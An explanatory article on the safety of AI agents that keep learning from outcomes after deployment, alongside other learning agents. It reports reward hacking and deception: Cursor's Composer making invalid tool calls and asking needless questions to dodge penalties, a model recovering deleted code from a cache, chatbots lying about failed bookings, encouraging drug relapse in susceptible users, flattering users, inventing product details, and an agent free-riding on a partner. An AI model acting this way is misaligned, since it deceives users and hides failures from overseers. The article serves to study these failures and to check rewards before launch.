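# Safety of Agents That Keep Learning From Outcomes Alongside Other Learning Agents

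## How agents learn from outcomes after deployment

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as answering a customer, running a command, editing a file or issuing a refund. Most current agents consist of a large language model together with the instructions, tools and stored notes around it. Developers usually train the model, test it and release it, and the agent then stays the same until the next release. Some agents, however, change their own behaviour while people are using them, based on how their past actions turned out. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines these as agents that modify their parameters, context, tools or architecture based on their own history or feedback, with the explicit aim of performing better later.

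A single round of testing cannot settle whether an agent is safe if it keeps learning after deployment. If the agent has changed since the test, the results describe an earlier version of it. If other agents around it have also been learning, it now operates under different conditions from those in the test.

An online shop uses an agent for customer service. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the agent can refund the money at once, ask for a photograph or pass the case to a person. The customer rates the case from one to five when it closes. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. The policy is stored in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), sometimes together with notes that the agent consults. The *reward* is the number or judgement that the operator computes from an outcome and uses to change the policy. The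 shop could use the rating minus three, so that five stars give +2 and one star gives −2. *Reinforcement learning* makes actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low ones less likely. It is *online* when the policy changes from the outcomes of its own actions while it is in use. A *version*, or checkpoint, is one fixed state of the policy between two updates.

### The update loop

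The loop has five steps: act, observe the outcome, compute a reward, update the policy, and redeploy. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Princeton built a system that runs all five continuously. The system has no direct connection to the core team of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent (The Decoder, *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*).

Four components run in parallel, without waiting for one another. A serving engine holds the current policy and answers requests. An environment server manages the places where agents act, which for a personal agent is the user's own device. A language model acts as the judge and computes rewards, and a trainer updates the policy's weights.

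When a user gives the agent a task, the user's software sends a request to the serving engine and the policy responds. The system labels the agent's main responses and tool results as training material and leaves out secondary work, such as tidying the agent's memory. It also tags every request with a session number to match each turn to the right conversation. The outcome of an action arrives with the next request, which contains whatever happened in between, such as the user's reply, the output of a command, or an error message. Wang and colleagues call this information the next-state signal.

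The judge takes two kinds of training signal from it. The *evaluative* signal is a score. The judge votes several times on whether the action went well (+1), badly (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes the reward. A customer who asks the same question again would produce a −1 without filling in any form. The *directive* signal is a correction. If the customer writes "you should have looked up my order number first", the message shows how the response should have differed, which a single number cannot convey. The judge condenses the correction into a short hint, and the same model then rescores its own earlier response with the hint added to the prompt. For each candidate token *v* (a word or piece of a word), the system computes

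Δ(v) = log π(v | prompt + hint) − log π(v | prompt)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the token. A positive Δ means that the model would have favoured the token more had it known the hint, so the update makes the token likelier. The evaluative signal exists for every scored turn but carries little information. The directive signal carries much more but exists only where somebody offered a usable correction. The trainer therefore adds the two losses together, with equal weight by default.

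The update itself needs limits. Wang and colleagues cap Δ because some of its values were extreme. In one tool-use experiment, the average response kept getting longer during training. Without the cap, half of the responses were eventually cut off at the length limit, compared with a fifth with the cap. The reward was not designed to encourage longer responses, so operators should not assume that every unwanted change comes from a badly written reward.

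In the personal-agent experiments, the trainer ran an update after every 16 samples. The system sends new weights to the serving engine at fixed boundaries, so no user gets a half-updated policy. None of the four components tests the new version before users receive it.

Two sets of experiments provide evidence that the loop works. For personal agents, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users working through school mathematics problems: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Each session opened with a fixed message that did not reveal the user's preference. The policy, a small 4-billion-parameter model, counted as adapted once its response to that message suited the user in three consecutive sessions. The table gives the average number of sessions this took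 over five trials and includes two commercial-style memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, for comparison.

| Method | Learning jointly from all three users | Learning from each user separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory, no weight change) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory, no weight change) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

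Wang and colleagues present weight updates as the more efficient method, but the table supports that only for joint learning. With separate learning, the three leading methods perform about equally overall, and Mem0 was clearly faster for the student (13.4 sessions against 19.2). They suggest that joint learning helped because the three objectives are linked inside the model. The three users' wishes were also compatible, which may have helped, since one response can combine plain formatting, a minimum length and a warm tone. Users with conflicting wishes would be a harder test. The student's reward came only from the student, so the policy learned to disguise machine-written homework without taking the school's view into account.

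The other experiments trained agents on command-line work, graphical interfaces, software repair and tool calls, using benchmark tasks in cloud-hosted environments. Adding the judge's step-by-step scores to the final outcome raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool calls and from 0.31 to 0.33 on graphical interfaces. The second gain is small, and the researchers measured it on tasks the agent had trained on.

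### Weights and memory

An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a general form that covers both cases:

θ(i+1) = f(θ(i), τ(i), r(i))

Here θ(i) is the state, before task *i*, of every part of the agent that can change (the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow). The trajectory τ(i) is the sequence of situations and actions in that task, r(i) is the feedback, and f is the update rule. In OpenClaw-RL, f is a training step on the weights, while in a memory-based agent, f writes a note. The designer chooses f to maximise the sum of some utility over all tasks. This utility typically measures performance, and it includes safety only if someone adds it.

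*Experience memory* is the store of past tasks and results that such an agent consults. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) describes a current design in which a service examines records of past runs for detours, omissions and steps that worked. From these it extracts procedures, each with its conditions for use and the steps to take, including required checks. When a similar task comes up, the service places the matching procedure in the agent's context. In the shop, a procedure might read, "for glassware, refund without a photograph; customers rate this highly." The agent would then handle the next glassware case differently, although its weights have not changed.

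Researchers disagree on whether a change in memory counts as a change in the agent. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mostly classes memory as a tool, so a "frozen" agent can work with tools that adapt. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness of memory, tools, prompts and workflows, and counts the agent as changed when either part changes. The wider definition is safer for someone deciding whether a system may run, because an operator's report that the model has not changed does not show that the agent behaves the same way. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had accumulated memory.

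The two routes differ in how much computation they need and how easily an operator can undo them. According to Jiang and colleagues, changing the weights takes heavy computation and risks erasing earlier skills, but it can alter the agent more broadly; changing the memory takes less computation, but the fixed model's abilities limit the gain. Wang and colleagues note that memory also lengthens every prompt. Its great advantage is that people can read it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as ordinary files, with a log of which agent and session each came from and an option to restore an earlier state. An operator can also restore an earlier version of the weights, but cannot open them and delete one bad lesson, because each update blends many cases into the same numbers.

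### A second learner

Even a lone learner changes the data it learns from. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, explain this with a thermostat. In *control feedback* the thermostat reads the temperature and switches on the furnace. In *behavioural feedback* it revises its own settings from past readings, so its current policy reflects data collected by earlier versions and shapes the data for later ones. In *exogenous feedback* the thermostat's surroundings respond. The people in the house dress differently, and their habits change the temperatures it measures next. Behavioural and exogenous feedback are both *feedback loops*, cycles in which a policy shapes the data used for the next update to itself or to another policy.

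Another learning agent is a part of the environment that adapts by design and on its own schedule. Suppose customers start filing claims through their own agents, which learn from the refunds they win. The shop's agent receives a reward of +1 for immediately refunding a genuine claim, −2 for immediately refunding a false one, and +0.4 for requesting a photograph in either case. While 10% of claims are false, an immediate refund earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which is more than 0.4, so the shop's agent learns to refund immediately. The customers' agents then learn that false claims win refunds. Once 60% of claims are false, an immediate refund earns an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8. The shop's agent should have switched to requesting photographs when false claims passed 20%, but the shop's records still come mostly from the earlier period, so immediate refunds still have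 the higher average reward in them.

In general, the value of an action *a* to one agent is

Q(a) = Σ μ(b) R(a, b)

summed over the other agent's possible actions *b*, where μ(b) is the probability that the other agent takes action *b* and R(a, b) is the resulting reward. R has not changed in the example. μ has, and with it the right answer. This is *non-stationarity*: change over time in the environment from which an agent learns, caused here by the other agent's learning. Data gathered against the other agent's old policy misdescribes its new one. Nor does retraining on fresh cases end the matter, because the shop's agent will then ask for photographs, false claims will stop paying, the claims agents will drop them, and immediate refunds will look best again.

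Reinforcement learning has a standard correction for data that an older version of the learner produced. The trainer weights each sample by the ratio of the new policy's probability for that action to the old policy's probability. OpenClaw-RL uses such a ratio and limits its influence outside the range 0.8 to 1.28. The shop has both probabilities for its own agent but not for its customers' agents, so it cannot reweight its records to match what those agents now do. Updating more often keeps the shop's data fresher, but it also makes the shop's behavior change faster for everyone learning from it.

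Stored notes go out of date in the same way, but this is harder to notice because a note about glassware looks the same in June as it did in March. Microsoft's service lets developers set an expiry time for memories, which is 30 days in its sample code. Microsoft offers the setting to improve retrieval and cut storage costs, but it also limits how long an agent can keep a lesson about other agents after their behaviour has changed.

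### Four arrangements of learners

How far one agent's learning disturbs another depends on what the two have in common.

*One shared policy in many copies* describes the joint column in the table above, where three users share one set of weights trained on their pooled experience. Every copy benefits from what any one copy encounters, but a mistaken lesson also reaches every copy at the next redeployment. The copies may also interact. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, the student used the agent to finish homework and the teaching assistant used it to grade that homework, so under joint learning a single update changed both the writer and the grader.

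With *separate policies and a common reward*, each agent has its own policy but all of them receive the same score. The shop could have one agent that sorts incoming cases and another that answers them, both rewarded with the customer's final rating. Although they share a goal, each agent's environment still changes as the other learns. The shared rating also doesn't show which agent was responsible for it. The sorting agent can get worse while the answering agent learns to compensate, and the score won't change until somebody replaces one of them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a product in which a lead agent hands parts of a job to specialists, each with its own model, prompt and tools. Training such a team on one score for the finished job would give it separate policies and a common reward.

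The shop's agent and the claims agents are *separate policies with rival rewards*, since one side's gain is at least partly the other's loss. Two organisations can create such a contest without designing it, when each deploys a learner and the learners meet. Neither operator can then inspect both sides. Lambert and colleagues give an example from traffic, where self-driving cars that each minimise travel time could crowd out the remaining human drivers and upset the accepted norms of the road.

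Finally, *agents that share only memory* may have different models and duties, but one writes notes that another reads. Anthropic's memory stores work like this, with separate permissions, so an organisation can make a common store read-only while each user's own store stays writable. Anthropic has added a scheduled process called "dreaming", which looks for patterns across sessions, including patterns that no single agent could see. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn from their mistakes*, dreaming reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions and builds a new store, leaving the original intact. Developers can approve the changes or let them take effect automatically. A lesson passes between these agents as soon as one reads it, without a training run during which someone might have checked it.

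### Why operators want it, and how far it has spread

The main argument for learning in deployment is that developers cannot simulate users well. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue from their work on the coding tool Cursor that the computer a coding agent works on is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not. Modeling the user introduces errors that learning from real users avoids. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in the two.

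In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the argument to work that nobody can rerun. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task in parallel, but they cannot fight the same court case or build the same business. Nobody can know what an organisation will use an agent for, or which mistakes the agent tends to make there, until it is in use. Conditions also change after release, as when the shop changes its returns policy or a supplier its packaging. Patel doubts the opposing view that models will learn well enough from a long context within one session, without weight updates from deployment. One of his reasons is that such learning disappears unless something carries it back into the weights.

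The argument is plausible, but the published evidence for it is weaker than it appears. OpenClaw-RL tests personal agents only with simulated users, which learning from real users is meant to replace.

By late 2026, learning through memory has reached products faster than learning by updating model weights. Anthropic offers shared memory as a public beta and dreaming as a research preview. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that dreaming launched in May. Microsoft (2026) lists its procedural memory as a public preview. Microsoft measured an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks, while Anthropic cites a customer, Rakuten, with 97% fewer first-pass errors. Vendors reported both figures, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the Rakuten figure was measured, so Microsoft's is the better guide to what a new user should expect.

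Fewer products update their model weights from live outcomes. Cursor has described a loop that can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. Intercom built reinforcement learning on real case resolutions for its customer service agent, Fin, which resolves 2 million queries a week, according to VentureBeat. The company says Fin's current model learned from the product's own production data. This is training on deployment outcomes, but it does not show that the policy keeps changing between releases. Patel complains that the large laboratories mostly leave such data unused.

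Other systems are still research projects. OpenClaw-RL has public code but no reported trial with real users. Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes two more prototypes as of September 2026. Google's Dream-RSI turns records of past searches into a simulator that can run new search strategies with little compute, and Microsoft's PlugMem condenses raw interactions into facts and skills. The products that do learn are either many copies of one policy or agents that share a memory. Two companies can also create rival learners without a product designed for that purpose, if each deploys an agent that learns.

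## Writing the reward and finding how agents exploit it

To train an agent on outcomes, an operator has to express what it wants as a number, and the number will leave something out. *Reward misspecification* is the gap between what the reward measures and what the operator wants. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well by exploiting that gap. The first example is Cursor, whose developers have published two mistakes in their reward along with their results.

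### Cursor's live training of Composer

According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described in March 2026 how it trains its coding agent, Composer, in real time. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor records how users respond to the current version in its editor, converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

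Jackson and colleagues give a technical reason for the speed, which is that they want the training data to come from the same version of the model they are about to update. Older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data gives a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch. Part of the noise comes from training on real users' requests. In a simulation, a trainer can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains in the Sequoia Capital interview. A real user's request produces only one attempt, and a bad one wastes the user's time. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first and uses live training only to improve a model that people already want to use.

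Cursor checked the result with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. For Composer 1.5, the gains were modest: the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the first two measures were also part of the reward. If they were, their improvement is weaker evidence than a gain in something the agent wasn't trained on. An agent could also raise the first measure by declining hard edits, since easy ones survive more often, and one of Composer's two hacks came close to this.

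### Escaping a bad score

Cursor's Composer model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call, so these examples never brought a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Some invented numbers show why this worked. Suppose that success pays +1 and failure −1, and that a discarded case counts as 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of

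0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and a broken call earns 0. The broken call is the better choice on every task where the chance of success is below 50%. Strictly speaking, discarding a case is different from paying 0 for it, since the trainer learns nothing from it at all. The effect here is the same. Honest attempts at hard tasks average −0.6, so training makes them less likely, and the probability they lose goes to whatever training leaves alone.

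Cursor's fix was to count broken calls as negative examples. At −1, a broken call is worse than an honest attempt with any chance of success, and the incentive disappears. More generally, let *s* be the reward for success, *f* the size of the penalty for failure, and *e* the reward for some way out of the task. An honest attempt with success probability *p* is worth more than the way out when

p > (f + e) / (s + f)

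With *s* = *f* = 1 and *e* = 0, the threshold is 50%. With *e* = −1, it is zero.

Cursor had used the same arithmetic on purpose in an earlier product. Tab is a small model that suggests a programmer's next change. Bad suggestions are distracting, so it should sometimes suggest nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of its reward: +0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for no suggestion. The formula gives a threshold of 0.25, so the model should make a suggestion when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones. A reward of zero for not trying was right for Tab because making no suggestion is sometimes the best response,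 whereas a broken tool call never helps.

The second hack is harder to fix because it relies on clarifying questions, which are sometimes useful. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so asking a question instead of editing carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Jackson and colleagues warn that the editing rate falls steeply if nobody intervenes, because nothing in their reward discouraged further questions. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward, but they don't describe the modification.

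A reward of −1 for every question would stop the agent from asking even when a request is ambiguous. The operator could instead give each question the reward for the edit that follows it, minus a small penalty for the user's trouble. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the penalty is 0.1. On an ambiguous request, an immediate edit has a 20% chance of success and is worth −0.6. If the user's answer raises the chance to 80%, asking first is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. On a clear request, an immediate edit has a 90% chance and is worth 0.8, while asking first raises the chance only to 92% and is worth 0.84 − 0.1 = 0.74. The agent should now ask when the request is ambiguous and edit immediately when it is clear. This works only if the operator can connect a question with an edit that may come an hour later, and Cursor expects such delays to grow as agents take on longer tasks.

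### What real users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and are less forgiving, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. The claim about simulation has good support. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that a later model, while training on artificial tasks, was able to recover a deleted function from a leftover cache file and decompile Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Both tricks would have counted as successes if the developers had looked only at the score.

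The half of the argument about users depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Both of Composer's published hacks arose because the reward didn't do this. Cursor discovered the drop in editing through its own monitoring, not from angry users. Still, coding is a favourable case for the argument, since a programmer soon discovers whether an edit works. Many other agents learn from approval that users give immediately, before anyone knows the outcome.

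Meta tested a reward of this kind on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which people leave on only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict the chance that a message would receive a Love reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained using this reward model, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real reaction rate.

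Han and colleagues then trained three versions with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight of the Love reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Love reactions, compared with no Love reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no Love reward | – | −4% | −16% |
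| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. So the model learned to say goodbye. In some conversations the strongest version did so at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Most of the extra reactions probably came from a warmer tone, which users may well have liked. The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, at 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. But the test contradicts any general claim that real users make hacks hard to sustain, because the version with the most obvious hack received the most approval from real users.

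The researchers found no complete remedy. They limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one, although the use of "bye" had already nearly tripled at that weight. They suggest that a later system should count the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, because when the two are added, a high Love score can make up for a useless answer.

Harm can also fall on a small group whose approval is easier to win. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users and small models that are now old, mainly one with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked with the users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained on them. In one setting, a tool for booking travel always failed, but the users could not see this, and the model learned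 to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice.

Two obvious remedies did badly. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the data, while the model's scores on safety benchmarks improved. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in several settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and with 2% of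 users susceptible they showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' reactions, so their experiment can't establish how common such users are. It does show that an average over all users can look fine while a few receive dangerous advice. Some real users will also deliberately give misleading feedback, which has the same effect on training.

OpenAI had a real failure of this type in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately,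 but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, and an agent can also learn to exploit a reward through memory.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had only their impression to weigh against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

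OpenAI trained and tested this model before releasing it as a batch update, and the model did not keep learning from the ratings it received afterwards. That made the failure easier to contain. The release began on Thursday 24 April, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about a day. A system on Cursor's five-hour cycle could release about 14 versions between Thursday and Sunday, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

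Cursor's claim that users expose hacks therefore holds only when users notice a hack, mind it and react before the trainer computes the reward. A broken tool call annoys a programmer immediately, but a traveller learns about a false booking days later, and a person who enjoys flattery may never complain about it.

### Competing for an audience

An agent that competes for customers has to please them more than its rival does. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how training models to do this affects their honesty. Two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task came with source material, such as a product description, and instructions to stay faithful to it.

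For each item, the model under training wrote two competing messages. An audience of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both. Each persona wrote down its thoughts and chose one message. The personas came from a collection of character biographies. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the trainer keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. The model then trains to make the winner more likely:

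L(RFT) = −log π(winner | source)

Their second method, *text feedback*, adds a second task, in which the model also learns to predict what each persona thought:

L(TFB) = L(RFT) − Σ log π(thoughts of persona i | source, both messages)

summed over the 20 personas. The idea is that a thought such as "I like that it mentions battery life" carries more information than a vote. Each model trained once through 1,024 items and then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new ones.

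GPT-4o checked the messages for harm. In sales, it checked for *misrepresentation*, meaning claims that might count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. In elections and social media, it checked for figures that did not appear in the source, which El and Zou class as disinformation. It also checked for populist language in elections and encouragement of unsafe acts on social media. The table shows the win rate against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50%, and the share of messages with each harm.

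| Task and model | Extra wins (RFT / TFB) | Harm | Untrained | RFT | TFB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 / +0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 / +5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 / +3.04 | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
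| Elections, Llama | +4.16 / +4.87 | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| | | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 / +7.51 | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.82 / +2.43 | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

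Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Nobody had explicitly trained the model to invent materials, but pitches with concrete, attractive details presumably won more often, and the reward included no check on whether the details were true.

Most of the harms were rare to begin with, so even large percentage increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Qwen's 57% increase in misrepresentation is about five more pitches in 1,024, and it came with almost no increase in sales. The summary also combines figures from different experiments. Its 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deception are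 both Llama's but come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's harms.

In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, unsupported figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the model still won more often. El and Zou don't explain this, but the audience may have liked a certain amount of numerical detail, true or not. After training with text feedback, the two models ended up close together (4.79% and 5.53%) after starting far apart. The same thing happened when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons with that audience. Populism and misrepresentation increased again, but unsupported figures in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The kind of harm therefore depends a good deal on the audience.

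El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which closely matches the simulated gain of about 6 points. The result is less certain than 925 independent choices would make it, because only 38 people made them, judging 49 products. More importantly, the study tested persuasion and didn't check whether participants could spot a false claim or would have minded one. A real buyer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real feedback might reduce the problem for this reason. That depends on whether the seller's reward is calculated after the return.

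The experiment had only one learner at a time. The rival message came from the same model in training and from a fixed model in testing. The experiment therefore shows how a reward for winning changes a single agent, but not whether two sellers that both keep learning would make each other change more.

### One score for a whole team

Agents on the same side raise a different problem, *credit assignment*, which means working out which action or which agent produced an outcome. This is already difficult with one agent. Composer may make hundreds of tool calls in a task, so a single failed call hardly affects the final reward. Cursor deals with this by inserting a short hint at the point of the mistake, much as OpenClaw-RL does with users' corrections.

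When agents share a reward, it is also hard to tell how much each one contributed. Suppose that a satisfied customer earns the shop's sorting agent and its answering agent +1 each. With invented numbers, customers are satisfied in 40% of cases when both agents work carelessly, 50% when only the sorting is careful, 70% when only the answering is careful, and 90% when both are. If the answering agent is careful, a careless sort still earns +1 in 70% of cases, and training reinforces it each time it does. Careful sorting earns 0.2 more on average, so with enough data the sorting agent should learn to be careful. But it has to detect that difference among the variation in reward that the other agent causes, and each additional agent adds more variation. If the sorting agent alone also receives a penalty of more than 0.2 for careful sorting, for example because it takes longer, then carelessness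 earns that agent more even though the team does worse. This is *free-riding*, which means collecting the shared reward while others do the work.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found something similar in a pair of agents that solve mathematics problems. One agent plans, the other carries out the reasoning, and both receive the same reward for the final answer. The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and seeing how much the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent often summarised or copied the planner, or returned a blank, and the planner did nearly all the work. Accuracy on 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems that could easily be chance. The loss of influence is therefore better evidence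 of a problem than the score, and an operator watching only the score would have seen almost no change.

The problem arose partly because the training formula divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, to avoid favouring long conversations. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both end in a correct answer, each turn of the shorter one counts three times as much. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short, so training reinforces them more strongly. Zhang and colleagues believe that the bias also holds for wrong answers, but this is less convincing, since the same division should penalise each turn of a short failure more heavily. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%. The full method, which also rewards each step for its measured influence and lets the reasoning agent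 discard its earlier work and start again, reached 78.4%.

A more general remedy is to reward each agent for what it adds. In game theory, an agent's *Shapley value* is its contribution averaged over every order in which the team could have formed. In the shop, careful sorting adds 10 points if the answering is careless (40% to 50%) and 20 if it is careful (70% to 90%), so its value is 15. Careful answering adds 30 or 40, so its value is 35. The two values add up to the full 50-point rise from 40% to 90%. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a training method that gives each agent the team's reward, a Shapley-style reward for its own contribution, and a further reward for using tools well.

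The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Two agents form four possible combinations, and ten form 1,024. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), even estimates based on samples require too much computation for teams of industrial size. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers approaches that require less. One compares results across a few team line-ups. Another has a language model read the whole record and judge what each agent contributed. Such a judge brings back the problem of approval, because an agent can gain by describing its work impressively.

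### Checking a reward before launch

The checks below use the shop's customer service agent, whose reward is the customer's rating minus three. The first five need only past cases and computing time.

1. *List every way a case can end, with its reward.* Include endings that produce no data, such as a case that the customer never rates or a tool call that crashes. Use the threshold formula to find when each way out beats an honest attempt. An ending that helps nobody should pay no more than a failure. A useful one, such as asking for a photograph or passing the case to a person, should take its reward from how the case finally turns out. In the shop, the list shows at once that refunding a false claim can earn the full +2.

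2. *Compare the reward with a slower measure that is harder to fake.* The shop could use claims that turned out to be false, or customers who wrote again within a month. Read the cases where the two disagree most. Good agreement is necessary but proves little about what will happen once training begins, as the Love reward showed after its correlation of 0.95.

3. *Score some deliberately bad policies.* Write simple rules by hand: refund everybody, always ask for a photograph, promise a refund and never send it, end every message with a warm goodbye. Run them on past cases, with simulated customers where the reply matters. If any of them outscores the present agent, correct the reward before training anything.

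4. *Train several test copies with the reward at different strengths.* Hacks that are faint at a low weight become obvious at a high one, as "bye" did at Meta. For each copy, count how often it takes each kind of action and measure things that the reward leaves out. Read its highest-scoring conversations. Then look separately at customers who might be easy to mislead, because a random sample can miss them. If they make up 2% of customers, a reviewer needs 149 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

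5. *In a team, replace one agent at a time with a trivial substitute.* The shop could replace its sorting agent with a rule that sends every case to the same queue. If the team's score hardly moves, either the agent contributes little or the reward can't detect its contribution.

6. *Run a small live test that a person can stop.* Decide beforehand which results would prevent a launch, and let experienced testers block it even when the numbers are good. OpenAI adopted this rule after withdrawing its update. The test has to last long enough for delayed harm to appear and include enough customers to measure it. With a signal as rare as the Love reaction, a million prompts per version were barely enough to confirm a 9.7% change.

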